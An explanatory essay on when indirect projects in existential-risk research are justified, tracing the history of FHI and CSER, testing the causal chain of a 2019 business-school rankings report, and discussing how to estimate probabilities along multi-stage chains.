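# Indirect projects in existential-risk research: when they are justified and when they dilute the field

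## What existential-risk organisations do and why their indirect projects are disputed

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A small number of research institutes, most of them at wealthy universities in Britain and the United States, study these risks and how to reduce them. Some of their projects would affect a risk within one or two steps. Many others would help only if a long series of uncertain events happened. For example, an editor might change a rule because of a report, the new rule might change what students learn, and further steps might follow over what may be decades. Defenders think such projects work or make later work possible. Critics think most of them achieve very little and draw the field away from its purpose.

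### The basic terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if its bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long term potential". Ord calls the destruction itself an "existential catastrophe", so a world can face existential risk for centuries without suffering the catastrophe. An existential catastrophe could be a disease that killed every human, or a collapse from which the survivors never recovered their culture, economy or technology, even if their descendants lived on for a very long time.

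The wider category, global catastrophic risk, covers risks of very severe worldwide harm from which recovery may be possible. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) use a threshold of at least a tenth of the world's population lost. They treat existential risks as the extreme cases within this category and say that neither definition is settled.

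A pandemic that killed one person in ten, after which societies rebuilt, would thus be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. How much that difference should matter to a donor is partly an ethical question. It matters enormously to people who count the loss of all future generations. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, report that the lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann disagrees. She holds that extinction would be bad because of the harm to the people living through it, which mostly removes the ethical gap between existential and lesser catastrophes. She sees work on topsoil loss or overfishing as central, though many of her colleagues consider it marginal.

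A direct project is meant to reduce a catastrophic risk in one or two steps. For example, engineers might write software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. If manufacturers installed it, a would-be attacker could no longer buy the parts of a dangerous virus. An indirect project depends on several uncertain steps to reduce the risk. One real example is a report that urged newspapers to rank business schools differently, in the hope that schools would teach more about sustainability and future managers would do less damage to the climate.

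A project's causal chain is the ordered series of steps, or links, by which it might change a risk. Even if every link holds, the project may have achieved nothing, because the final event might have happened anyway. A project should therefore be judged by its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In 2019, for example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge reported that its researchers and colleagues at Oxford had sent advice on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) to a United Nations panel. The panel chose this advice as one of five submissions, out of more than 150, to highlight at an online public meeting. The selection shows that the panel noticed the advice, but not how much the advice changed what the panel went on to do.

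### How the field formed

Novelists and worried scientists wrote about human extinction long before 2002, but the first institute with existential risk among its core subjects was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. FHI said in its closing statement that it had tried to shield researchers from ordinary academic pressures so that they could study big questions about civilisation. Sandberg, one of its long-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it started with three salaried researchers besides the director. A 2008 book and conference on global catastrophic risks brought an academic community together. At its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.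 Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy but concedes that his account is not unbiased.

The cosmologist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012. A forum post from its first year, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, explained that the founders had announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then an administrator at FHI, became its founding executive director.

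Beard and Torres sort the field's research into three waves. Bostrom's early work typifies the first, which drew on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Its researchers took one cause at a time, such as an engineered disease or a badly designed superintelligent machine, traced how it could lead to disaster, and looked for a point where that process could be stopped. The second wave grew with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and with longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in that calculation. The third wave came out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Its researchers treat catastrophe as arising from many interacting systems, and they ask what makes societies vulnerable as well as what might strike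 them. The waves overlap, with none replacing another, and many scholars have moved between them.

Both of the later waves offered reasons for pursuing projects with long causal chains. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher whose thesis gave longtermism its fullest early statement, included "broad" strategies, such as improving education, science or the political system, alongside "targeted" ones aimed at a particular risk. Third-wave researchers argue that if a catastrophe can emerge from interactions between food supply, trade, ecosystems and governments, then many conditions are at least relevant to it. Neither argument shows how much any one condition matters, which a funder with a fixed budget needs to know.

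### The 2019 exchange

In 2019 CSER posted a public version of a six-month report to its management board on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement. The report gives a fair idea of what such an organisation does. In about five months, CSER's researchers had published seven papers and a book on extreme events, run an AI safety workshop with more than 20 papers at a leading AI conference, and advised United Nations, European Union and US government bodies. One researcher had been running exercises in which participants, some from leading AI laboratories, played through possible futures of AI. Another was helping South African groups develop cheap tests for viruses. The report also listed BBC articles with more than 1.5 million views, an art exhibition, and philosophy papers on fairness and population ethics.

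Hardly any of this work is direct in the strict sense, because a paper or workshop does not reduce risk until somebody acts on it. The dispute that followed is therefore better understood as being about how many steps may separate a project from a reduction in risk, and how much evidence must support those steps.

Readers picked out two items: the report on business-school rankings, and the news that Partha Dasgupta, the economist who chaired CSER's board, would lead a British government review of the economics of biodiversity. Haydn, who answered for CSER, defended both on much the same grounds. He wrote that climate change and biodiversity loss contribute to existential risk, and that the projects might influence people in a position to act.

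A commenter called John asked how biodiversity loss could create existential risk, and how big the risk was. Haydn replied that sudden shifts in ecosystems deserved study as a possible risk factor, meaning a condition that raises existential risk without itself being the catastrophe. One response was that such factors are plentiful, "including all contemporary political and economic problems", so the question is how much each one adds. A critic of the rankings report said that it relied on a very long chain of steps and was unlikely to do much compared with other approaches unless evidence supported each step. The critic also saw in it a "good-by-association fallacy", which means assuming that a project is a good use of resources because the problem it addresses is important.

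Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then co-director of CSER, answered that a centre can have three sound reasons for taking on such projects. First, there may be good evidence or argument that an indirect approach works, alone or as part of a wider set of activities. Second, a project may build working ties with organisations likely to matter later and make them more willing to take the centre's judgement seriously. Third, people who take part in the work of institutions learn how to deal with them, a skill the centre will need when it has an urgent request.

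He expanded on this position when discussing biodiversity. Nobody yet knows all the right actions against existential risk. Some risks are still undiscovered, some are understood but have no clear solution, and some have a clear solution that nobody knows how to get adopted. On this view, helping officials with risks they already accept is a way to prepare for when the right actions are known. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that the field needs "purists" and that at some point it will have to press governments hard on a single risk. In 2019 he thought most of his colleagues would say it was too early to do this for transformative AI. That judgement applies to 2019, and the case for preparation weakens as the time to act approaches.

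His three reasons need different kinds of proof. A funder can check whether a chain works by examining each link. Contacts, reputation and skill are harder to verify, because almost any project that brings researchers and officials together will produce a little of each. These reasons would justify nearly any project unless the centre can name the body it wants to reach and the later work that will depend on it.

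Ó hÉigeartaigh added that centres are not entirely free to choose their projects. Funders attach conditions, and not every organisation is funded by people who care mainly about existential risk. Researchers, particularly those in universities, also need to maintain their standing in their home disciplines to stay effective.

FHI's history supports his view. Sandberg recalls that members felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise, and he cites a complaint that the lack of unrestricted money forced the institute to "do some work that is less relevant to the important problems". Between 2013 and 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million, about a fifth of the institute's funding up to 2016, to study whether insurers endanger the whole industry by all relying on the same models of catastrophe. Sandberg judges the work useful and indirectly linked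 to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". Larger grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, later gave the institute much more freedom. Sandberg is a fairly good witness on this point because he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the less relevant work.

Still, a constraint explains why a centre took on a project, not whether the project lowers any risk. It can change how the project compares with direct work, though. If a funder would pay for nothing else, the project has not taken that money from direct work, and the field mainly gives up the researchers' time.

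The critic conceded that Ó hÉigeartaigh was probably right that most existential-risk organisations will have some outputs whose relevance is less obvious, and denied having accused CSER of not understanding priorities. But outsiders cannot easily evaluate the reasons for an indirect project, especially when it is listed alongside direct ones, and reasons for doing some indirect work do not show that the present mix is right. The critic also wondered how much indirect work the field needs. More of it would probably bring acceptance sooner but also raise the risk that "existential risk" is diluted by being applied to harms that do not meet its definition, and that other organisations co-opt the term to gain attention or money for their own aims.

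Ó hÉigeartaigh did not estimate how much a given project adds to a centre's standing, and the critic offered no measure of dilution. The field has gained some acceptance since then. Sundaram and Mani point to a 2022 American law on managing global catastrophic risks and to growing interest at the United Nations, though they connect this with the Covid-19 pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Crediting any of it to indirect projects would require separate evidence.

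Part of the disagreement is factual. A commenter in the biodiversity thread asked CSER whether existential risk is spread over many risk factors or concentrated in a few. If it is spread widely, an organisation does well to take whatever openings officials offer, but if a few dangers account for most of it, drawing a minister's attention to a lesser one is a distraction, however carefully the advice is worded. John had already argued that political attention to existential risk is scarce. Ó hÉigeartaigh denied that attention is a fixed quantity, and thought there was a "huge, huge space" for policymakers to care more. He expected that a few big actions at the right times would reduce the risk, and that many smaller ones would make them possible. That is plausible, but it makes the value of each small action depend on whether it helps bring about a big one.

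Anyone proposing, funding or judging an indirect project can work through a series of questions. They are ordered so that a bad answer to an early one may make the rest unnecessary.

1. What are the links in the causal chain, and what evidence supports each of them?
2. How large an effect remains at the end, given the chance that each link fails and the time lag, the years between doing the project and its effect on the risk?
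3. What could the same people and money achieve in a direct project?
4. If the case rests on networks, who are the contacts, and what later work will use them?
5. If it rests on credibility, which audience will listen, and will standing earned on one subject carry over to existential risk?
6. Does the project stretch the term "existential risk" to harms that do not meet the definition?
7. How much of an organisation's work should be indirect, how should it report that work to outsiders, and what result would make it stop?

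## Writing out the causal chain and testing each link

The weak links in an indirect project's causal chain are easier to see when you start from the risk and work backwards. People who propose these projects usually start from the other end, saying that a centre will publish a report, editors will read it, and changes will follow. Almost any chain sounds reasonable in that order, because each step only has to follow plausibly from the last.

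### The procedure

The first step is to state the final effect, including which risk should fall, over what period, and through whose actions. "Helps with climate change" is too vague to judge, but people can debate whether a project will lead to "large companies emit less in the 2040s than they otherwise would." The next step is to ask what would have to happen immediately before that effect, and to keep asking until the answer is the project itself. Working backwards makes it easier to notice other ways of producing the same result at each step, which people tend to miss when they start from the project.

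Each link then needs to be worded so that it could turn out to be false. Hardly anyone would deny that rankings influence business schools, so stating the link that way doesn't test it. A testable version specifies who does what, by when, and compared with what: "Within five years of a newspaper starting to grade sustainability teaching, the schools it ranks will have expanded that teaching more than similar schools it doesn't rank." If both groups change at the same pace, the claim is wrong.

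Beside each claim go three notes.

- **Evidence.** This has to bear on the link itself. Proof that climate change is serious and that business schools are powerful leaves open whether one of them affects the other.
- **Rival explanation.** Something other than the project may have produced the same event.
- **More direct way.** If a shorter route leads to the same step, the earlier links may be unnecessary even if they all hold.

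Some chains fork. A change in rankings could affect both what schools teach and whom they admit, and each route needs its own list of claims. Researchers should write these claims down before any results arrive, because afterwards it is tempting to report only the claims that came true. They can begin by checking the link that is easiest to check and most likely to fail. Combining the separate judgements into one estimate is a further problem.

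### The business-school rankings report

*Business School Rankings for the 21st Century* (Pitt-Watson and Quigley, 2019), the report that puzzled readers of CSER's update in 2019, is a good test case because seven years have passed and much of the record is public. Pitt-Watson and Quigley wrote it under the auspices of the United Nations Global Compact, which promotes responsible business, with money from the asset manager Aviva Investors. It draws on published research, two roundtables, a webinar, and dozens of interviews with schools, accreditation agencies and publishers of rankings. It criticizes the publishers for judging schools largely by graduates' pay and alumni opinion and hardly looking at what schools taught.

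CSER described the chain in its launch notice: rankings strongly influence schools, which influence their students, "the next generation of decision-makers". Haydn supplied the connection to climate change when readers asked. Written backwards, as claims that could be false, the chain looks like this:

1. Lower emissions from large companies would reduce existential risk by a worthwhile amount.
2. Some managers would cut their companies' emissions further than law and prices already push them to.
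3. Students who receive more sustainability teaching are more likely to become such managers.
4. Schools teach more sustainability when a ranking gives marks for it.
5. Because of the report, newspapers gave more marks for such teaching than they otherwise would have.

The critic in the 2019 exchange made a similar list, running from climate change down to the effect of rankings on curricula. The critic accepted that last link as something that "seems to happen", but left out the claim that the report changed the rankings, the only link on which CSER reported any success.

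### From the report to the rankings

CSER told readers that Quigley had launched the report at events in Davos and Shanghai, and that four days later the *Financial Times* (FT) announced a "complete review of their methodology". In its list of highlights, CSER credited the report with "contributing to the two leading business school rankers reviewing their methodology", without naming the second ranker.

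Four days is very little time for a newspaper to read a report and decide to rebuild a ranking. The Davos discussion took place on 23 January 2019, so the announcement came on about 27 January, just as the FT was publishing its annual MBA ranking. UVA Darden (2019), the University of Virginia's business school, was celebrating its result on 28 January. A newspaper that has just published a ranking has its own reasons to discuss its method. Interviews with ranking publishers during the report's preparation may have influenced an editor before it came out, but we cannot tell from the dates alone.

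CSER also cited a supporting letter in the FT from "two dozen business leaders". Pitt-Watson and Quigley co-wrote it, and many of the signatories were deans, academics and heads of accreditation bodies. Two were CSER's own Ó hÉigeartaigh and Simon Beard. *Letter in the Financial Times on business school rankings* (CSER, 2019) reproduces the full text, which opens by congratulating the newspaper on a review it had already announced, so the letter cannot have prompted the review. It is fair evidence that Pitt-Watson and Quigley had assembled a coalition, but not independent evidence that they had influenced the FT.

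The most useful check is the baseline of what the FT was already doing. Byrne (2019), in *Stanford Repeats At No. 1 In Financial Times 2019 MBA Ranking*, reported that the newspaper had dropped its measure of PhD graduates and added one for corporate social responsibility. The new measure made up 3% of the total and was based on the share of core teaching hours spent on social responsibility, ethics, and social and environmental issues. Since this ranking appeared within days of the Davos launch, the FT must have designed the measure and gathered the schools' figures before the launch.

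The people involved confirm that the FT's measure came before the report. In GMAC's launch press release, *Business School Rankings for the 21st Century Report*, the FT's global education editor, Andrew Jack, said that the newspaper had "already modified" its rankings to include factors such as social responsibility. Pitt-Watson and Quigley call the measure "a great start" in their footnotes. One of their interviewees, from an influential ranking publication, said that his organisation had been trying for years to find a way of counting ethics or sustainability. The report therefore cannot have caused the FT to start counting such teaching.

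An evaluator who read only *Financial Times 2024 MBA Ranking* (Schmitt and Byrne, 2024) would think the FT began measuring environmental, social and governance (ESG) and net-zero teaching in 2023, four years after the report, and might well give the report the credit. The article says the FT added the measure "for the first time ever" that year, but Byrne himself had described a very similar one in 2019. The later version has a new name and explicitly covers ways for organisations to reach net-zero emissions, though it still counts a share of core teaching hours.

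The review moved slowly. In July 2021, Jack (2021), in *response to IFSAM webinar final statement on management research*, was still discussing a consultation on the method, intended partly to reflect schools' effect on society. The large changes came in February 2023, when the FT altered, added or removed 15 of its 21 measures, according to Byrne (2023), in *Financial Times 2023 MBA Ranking*. The table compares some of the 2019 report's suggestions with those changes and with the 2026 weights in *Should You Trust the Financial Times Global MBA Ranking 2026?*, a guide by the admissions consultancy Menlo Coaching.

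| Suggestion in the 2019 report | What the FT did |
|---|---|
| Remove the measure of pay increase, or reduce its weight | Cut it from 20% to 16% in 2023, and all pay measures together from 40% to 32% |
| Raise the weight of sustainability and ethics teaching from 3% to 10% or more (the view of several interviewees) | Weighted ESG and net-zero teaching at 3% in 2026 |
| Measure the range of fields that graduates enter | Added a 3% measure of the sectors students worked in before the course |
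| Add environmental and social criteria, for example in teaching, research and hiring | Added a 4% measure of the school's own carbon footprint |
| Improve the balance between practitioners and PhD-holders among teachers | Still gave 5% for teachers with doctorates in 2026 |

Only the reduced weight on pay closely matches a suggestion, and many other people had already wanted it. Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, had asked for less emphasis on pay in a 2015 speech that the report quotes. *How MBA Rankings Are Evolving* (2023), from AACSB, the largest of the accreditation agencies, also gives a commercial explanation. It attributes the changes to a growing interest in return on investment, as courses became more expensive and jobs less certain. In the same revision, the FT raised the weight of its two measures, value for money and aims achieved, from 6% to 10%.

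The carbon measure does little for this chain, even though it looks like a success for the report's cause. Byrne explains that the FT scores a school on the year by which it aims to reach net zero and on whether it has recently published an emissions audit. A school can therefore raise its score without changing what it teaches. If the measure reduces emissions, it does so more directly, by cutting those of the campus, which are much smaller than those of the companies its graduates may run.

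The FT carried out a review, but nothing on the public record shows that the report caused it or shaped its outcome. The chain depends on the marks for teaching, which had the same weight in 2026 as in the week of the launch.

The FT's reasons for caution suggest that the weight may not rise soon. In a June 2026 AACSB interview, *Should Media Shape the Business School Agenda?*, Jack said the newspaper was trying to build up its measures of environmental and social impact. He added that alumni, whom the FT polls every year, still put salary first, and that other outcomes are hard to measure and to attribute to a school.

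A more direct way to get a ranking that rewards sustainability teaching is to publish one, as the magazine Corporate Knights had already done before the report. In Corporate Knights' *2025 Better World MBA Methodology* (2025), the proportion of core courses that include sustainable-development themes determines 90% of the score. However, few applicants may choose a school by such a ranking. One ranking publisher told Pitt-Watson and Quigley that no charity or company could match the influence of the FT or *The Economist*, and that change would have to come from "the UN or its equivalent". That is a reasonable argument for trying to change the FT ranking, and for doing so in the United Nations' name, but it does not make the attempt more likely to succeed.

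### From rankings to curricula

There is good evidence that business schools care about rankings. Pitt-Watson and Quigley cite a study of 255 deans, most of whom did not think rankings reflected course quality but felt obliged to attend to them. The same study found that deans were more likely to lose their jobs if their school fell in certain rankings. An interviewee at a highly ranked school said deans' contracts now tie bonuses to rankings. Christensen Hughes and Sommer (2019) recorded in *Dialogue at Davos* that participants at the launch meeting made a similar point about deans' performance reviews.

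Schools' responses are less encouraging. Interviewees described schools that reported average bonuses only for graduates who had received one. Others first admitted weaker students to a different master's course and moved them to the MBA a year later. One school that had dropped in a ranking gave recruiters valet parking and a concierge desk. Schools also made more serious changes, such as hiring more women and turning away inspiring teachers who lacked doctorates. All of these are changes to staffing, admissions, services or data. The major rankings had hardly covered course content, so schools had had little chance to show how they would respond to one that did.

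The interviews are mixed on that question. One respondent said that if a subject counted towards the rankings, "overnight we would be teaching it". Another called curriculum change "glacial", with each year's teaching much like the last, adjusted for what the staff were researching. Both could be right if schools rename courses quickly but rewrite them slowly. A new syllabus may also change little in the classroom. The Davos participants observed that an instructor can play down sustainability even when it is on the syllabus, which teaches students that it does not really matter.

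The size of the reward matters too. In 2019, pay carried more than thirteen times the weight of responsibility teaching. Poets & Quants' *10 Biggest Takeaways in the Financial Times 2019 MBA Ranking* (2019) reports that Stanford came first overall that year, although it, Harvard and Wharton all lagged on the new measure. A top school with very well-paid graduates can ignore a measure worth 3% of the ranking, and Pitt-Watson and Quigley feared that schools would. A small reward may matter more lower down. Byrne quotes the FT's remark that schools ranked from 15th to 38th differed relatively little, and the 51 below them were similarly bunched. With scores that close, a few extra hours of teaching could move a school several places. If the measure has changed curricula anywhere, it has probably done so in the middle of the table.

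By 2024 the pattern at the top looked much the same. Schmitt and Byrne reported that two Spanish schools, IE and IESE, led the ranking for ESG and net-zero teaching. Yale, at 14th, was the highest of the well-known American schools, while Wharton was 61st, Harvard 90th and Stanford 94th out of 100. These ranks don't establish whether the link has failed at the most famous schools, because they are relative. If every school doubled its hours, Stanford would still be 94th. The schools also report the hours themselves, and Schmitt and Byrne found the low American ranks hard to believe.

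Student demand is also a strong rival explanation for any growth in such teaching. Jack told Vieira, in an interview for the London School of Economics, that students increasingly want courses on climate change and sustainability. Schmitt and Byrne, in the same article that puts Stanford near the bottom, say that one would struggle to find a business school that has not addressed the subject. If schools that do badly on the measure are adding courses too, something other than the measure may be driving them.

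Nobody in this debate has reported a comparison that would separate these explanations. A researcher could collect published core-course descriptions from before and after 2019, both for ranked schools and for accredited schools outside the ranking. Corporate Knights already scores such descriptions from public data, so the method exists. If the ranked schools' scores had risen more than the other schools' scores, the link would have some support. If the ranked schools' self-reported hours had risen while their course descriptions stayed the same, relabelling would be the more likely explanation.

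Other rankings may also offset whatever the FT achieves. Byrne described U.S. News as the most influential ranking within the United States, and in 2023 it moved in the opposite direction from the FT, raising the combined weight of pay and employment from 35% to 50%, as AACSB reported. An American dean who wanted to do well in both rankings would have had good reason to put graduates' salaries first.

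Schools can also leave a ranking. In AACSB's *Are MBA Rankings Still Relevant* (2021), an IESE director suggested that some schools might have used the pandemic to reconsider rankings in which they traditionally do badly. Several famous schools have since disappeared from the FT's list for a time. There is little evidence that its environmental measures were the reason, though some commentators make that connection. Byrne found that Wharton was missing in 2023 because too few alumni had answered the survey. Columbia, second in 2025, dropped out in 2026 for the same reason, according to BlueSky Thinking's *MIT Sloan is #1 in FT MBA Ranking 2026*. Stanford was absent that year for the second time running. The article raises the possibility that Harvard will follow Stanford in finding the diversity and carbon criteria too disadvantageous, but this is conjecture.

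Whatever the reason, a ranking puts no pressure on a school that doesn't take part in it. This creates a trade-off for the reformers, because a 10% weight would give schools a stronger reason to change their courses but would also give those that score badly a stronger reason to leave the ranking.

The more direct way to change curricula would be through the accreditation agencies, which inspect courses and send reviewers to schools. Pitt-Watson and Quigley found them sympathetic to sustainability. But the agencies do not prescribe a curriculum, their reports are confidential, and fewer than 1% of schools lose their accreditation in a year, so they exert little pressure on a school that has already passed.

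### From curricula to conduct and emissions

Pitt-Watson and Quigley's evidence that teaching changes conduct comes mostly from students. They cite experiments in which economics students were more likely than other groups to free-ride on other people's contributions and less likely to behave generously. Wang and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether even brief exposure to ideas from business education changes how people act. They concluded that people who choose business or economics tend to be less generous from the start, and that the competitive culture of these courses then strengthens the tendency. A 2001 Aspen Institute survey found that MBA students' priorities shifted over two years from customers and product quality towards shareholder value.

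This is reasonable evidence that business education can influence attitudes and behaviour in the short term, but it falls well short of establishing the claim in the chain. A student keeping more money in an experiment is very different from a manager deciding whether to close a coal plant, and the paper cites no study that follows graduates into companies and measures what happens to emissions.

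The experiments also concern a different kind of teaching, since they test the effect of teaching models in which people are rational and selfish. If the experiments support any reform, it is to teach less of that material or to teach it more critically. The FT counts the hours a school gives to social and environmental issues, and a school could add those hours without changing its finance courses.

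The added hours also may not help. Pitt-Watson and Quigley acknowledge that ethics courses can improve or worsen students' conduct, depending on how schools teach them. They say that a good course can improve "eventual behaviour in the business world", but the title of the 2005 study they cite refers to students' *perception* of a link between ethical behaviour and business results.

A better test would look at companies that changed their chief executive for reasons unrelated to performance, such as retirement. It would check whether emissions fell more under successors who had taken courses with a large sustainability component than under those who had not. Researchers would still have to allow for selection, since people who already care about the climate are more likely to choose such courses, and boards that want to cut emissions are more likely to hire those people.

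A second route is through student selection and does not depend on teaching. Interviewees said that rankings based on pay discourage schools from admitting people who plan to work for charities or start businesses. An early developer of an influential ranking said that the worst possible student for a school's position would be a successful chief executive who used the MBA to move into charity work. Reducing the weight of pay weakens that incentive a little, so the FT's 2023 change may have changed admissions more than teaching. The evidence for this route comes from interviews, and someone would still have to show that a different intake leads to lower emissions.

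Prices, regulations and boards also limit what a willing manager can do. The critic in 2019 asked why anyone should work through business schools when a carbon tax or a campaign aimed at companies would affect emissions sooner. A student who began a two-year MBA in autumn 2023, after the FT's revision, would have graduated in 2025 and might need another decade or two to gain authority over a large company's emissions. By then, the decisions that matter most for the climate may already have been made.

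The number of schools is a lesser problem. More than 16,000 institutions award business qualifications and the FT ranks only about 100 MBA courses, but graduates of the most selective schools probably hold a disproportionate share of senior posts. The final link, from emissions to existential risk, depends on how large a risk factor climate change is, which is uncertain. That uncertainty affects every climate project, so it is not a reason to prefer this one.

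### What the case can show about CSER's choice

CSER added its name to a nearly finished piece of work, so the evidence counts less heavily against it than if it had spent two years and a large grant on this chain. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained in the 2019 thread that Quigley had done most of the work in 2018, on a project at Cambridge's Judge Business School, while she was an outside collaborator of CSER's. She joined CSER's staff, on a part-time salary, in the month the report came out. GMAC lists CSER as one of eleven contributing organisations.

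CSER therefore had to decide whether to co-brand the report. Ó hÉigeartaigh's reasons for doing so were that the work was good, the subject fell within CSER's remit, people who knew the field thought its aims timely, and it offered contacts and some reputational benefit. Since co-branding took so little effort, even a small chance of a small effect might be enough to justify it. The critic partly agreed, guessing that the opportunity had come along and needed little effort, but still doubted that it had been a great use of time.

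CSER's next steps also count in its favour. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that other projects had a higher priority for existential risk. Quigley might supervise someone to follow up the rankings work, but only if CSER found money that it could not have used for existential-risk research. She had turned to the investment policies of large institutions and accepted a post advising the university on its investments and its dealings with companies as a shareholder. An investor who presses a company to cut emissions is also trying to change how managers behave, but does not have to work through rankings, a curriculum and a twenty-year career.

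If CSER contributed little, the report would almost certainly have appeared without CSER's help, and CSER can claim only a small share of whatever the report achieved. CSER's update listed the report among the centre's highlights and credited it with helping to bring about two reviews, but did not state how much of the work CSER had done. A reader would have needed Ó hÉigeartaigh's later reply to judge the entry properly.

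It would be unfair to judge CSER's January 2019 decision by later events, since nobody there could have known that the weight for teaching would be the same in 2026 or that U.S. News would increase its emphasis on pay. But the main weaknesses were visible in the report itself. It said that the FT had already introduced the measure, warned that schools might ignore a 3% weight, and offered evidence about students where the chain needed evidence about managers. CSER could have found all of this by spending an afternoon checking the five claims, and would probably then have described the report more modestly but still supported it.

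We also can't infer much about indirect projects in general from one case. Readers picked this report because its connection with existential risk looked remote, so the report is likely to be weaker than most related work.

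## Estimating the effect of a long chain

Once each link in a causal chain has its own testable claim, the obvious way to combine the judgements is to multiply them. For a chain of four links, the chance that the whole chain holds is:

P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × P(L₃ given L₁ and L₂) × P(L₄ given L₁, L₂ and L₃)

Each term is the probability that a link holds if all the earlier links have held. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so people can dispute only the figures that go into it. If each of four links has a 50% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 6.25% chance. At 80% each, which is optimistic for a claim like "editors will change their rules because of this report", the chance is 41%, so even a chain of four likely steps will probably break somewhere.

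The 41% figure overstates the project's effect if some of the steps would have happened anyway. Suppose the editors have an 80% chance of changing their rules with the report and a 70% chance without it, and each of the remaining three steps has an 80% chance of success in either case. The final event then has a 41% chance with the project and a 36% chance without it, so the project raises the probability by about five percentage points.

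### Partial effects, shared causes and parallel routes

Most links in an indirect project can partly succeed. For example, schools that could gain marks for sustainability teaching might add only two hours of it to a course. The relevant figure for a link like this is the average share of the effect that it passes on. If each of four links has an 80% chance of working, but passes on only a quarter of the effect when it does, then each passes on 20% on average and the chain passes on 0.16%. Multiplying only the four 80% figures would give a result about 250 times too high. Some links amplify the effect. If ten countries copy one country's law, the multiplier for that link is well above one.

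Links can also share a cause. Imagine a project that needs four decisions from the same ministry. Each decision has a 90% chance of going the right way if the ministry is receptive and a 10% chance if it is hostile, and the proposer thinks the two cases equally likely. Each decision on its own therefore has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances gives 6.25%. The true chance is about 33%, because a receptive ministry will probably decide all four the right way. The formula gives the same answer if the chance of each decision is conditional on the earlier ones having gone the right way. Those chances are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, since every favourable decision is evidence that the ministry is receptive. Nearly all the uncertainty is about the ministry's attitude, so the proposer should try to find that out first.

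Dependence can weaken a chain too. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* gives the example of drawing two aces from a pack. The chance of the first is one in 13, but the chance of the second is only one in 17, because one ace is already gone. Similarly, a centre that uses up an official's patience on its first request is less likely to get the second favour it needs later.

A single chain also leaves out other ways of reaching the same end. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27.1% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.9³). This is a good argument for a varied programme of indirect work only if the routes are independent. Suppose all three depend on the same minister reading the same report, which has a 20% chance, and each route then independently has a 50% chance of working. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 17.5%.

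### The charge of a multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people should not estimate probabilities in stages at all. His main example, in the wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

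The article allows that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's mistake was more likely in the probabilities he gave the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages he was expected to fail is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances at the fifth and sixth should be well above 50%.

Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's full criticism of estimates that multiply the probabilities of many stages. Yudkowsky argues that people use unconditional probabilities, or try to condition on the earlier stages but don't change their minds enough when they only imagine those stages succeeding. He says they also forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage. He adds that because people prefer middling probabilities, a motivated sceptic will be tempted to push the total towards zero by listing more stages, as anyone could.

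Kaufman was defending his estimate of whether cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional, and that he had left out the main alternative, physically reviving the body, because he gave it less than a 0.1% chance. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would make him sign up, so he wasn't a motivated sceptic.

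He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages have succeeded, and he counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also concedes that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" failures that together they came to 75%. But he defends the method in general with the example of conversion funnels, in which a business estimates what share of visitors will complete each step towards a purchase. He says these estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate directly. The example is fair, but a business can count how many visitors reach each step, and someone proposing an indirect project usually has no comparable data.

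Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a more prominent use of the method. It splits the claim that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, with conditional probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith warned that this estimate could be too low, because forecasters may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each added premise lowers the total, and because the catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. But he added that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

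The AI researcher Nate Soares argued, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that the warnings had not been enough. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.5% for six. Soares's own quick figures gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six, so how he divided the argument changed his answer by eight percentage points, even though he was watching for the problem. The gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's is much larger than that, so most of their disagreement must be about the premises.

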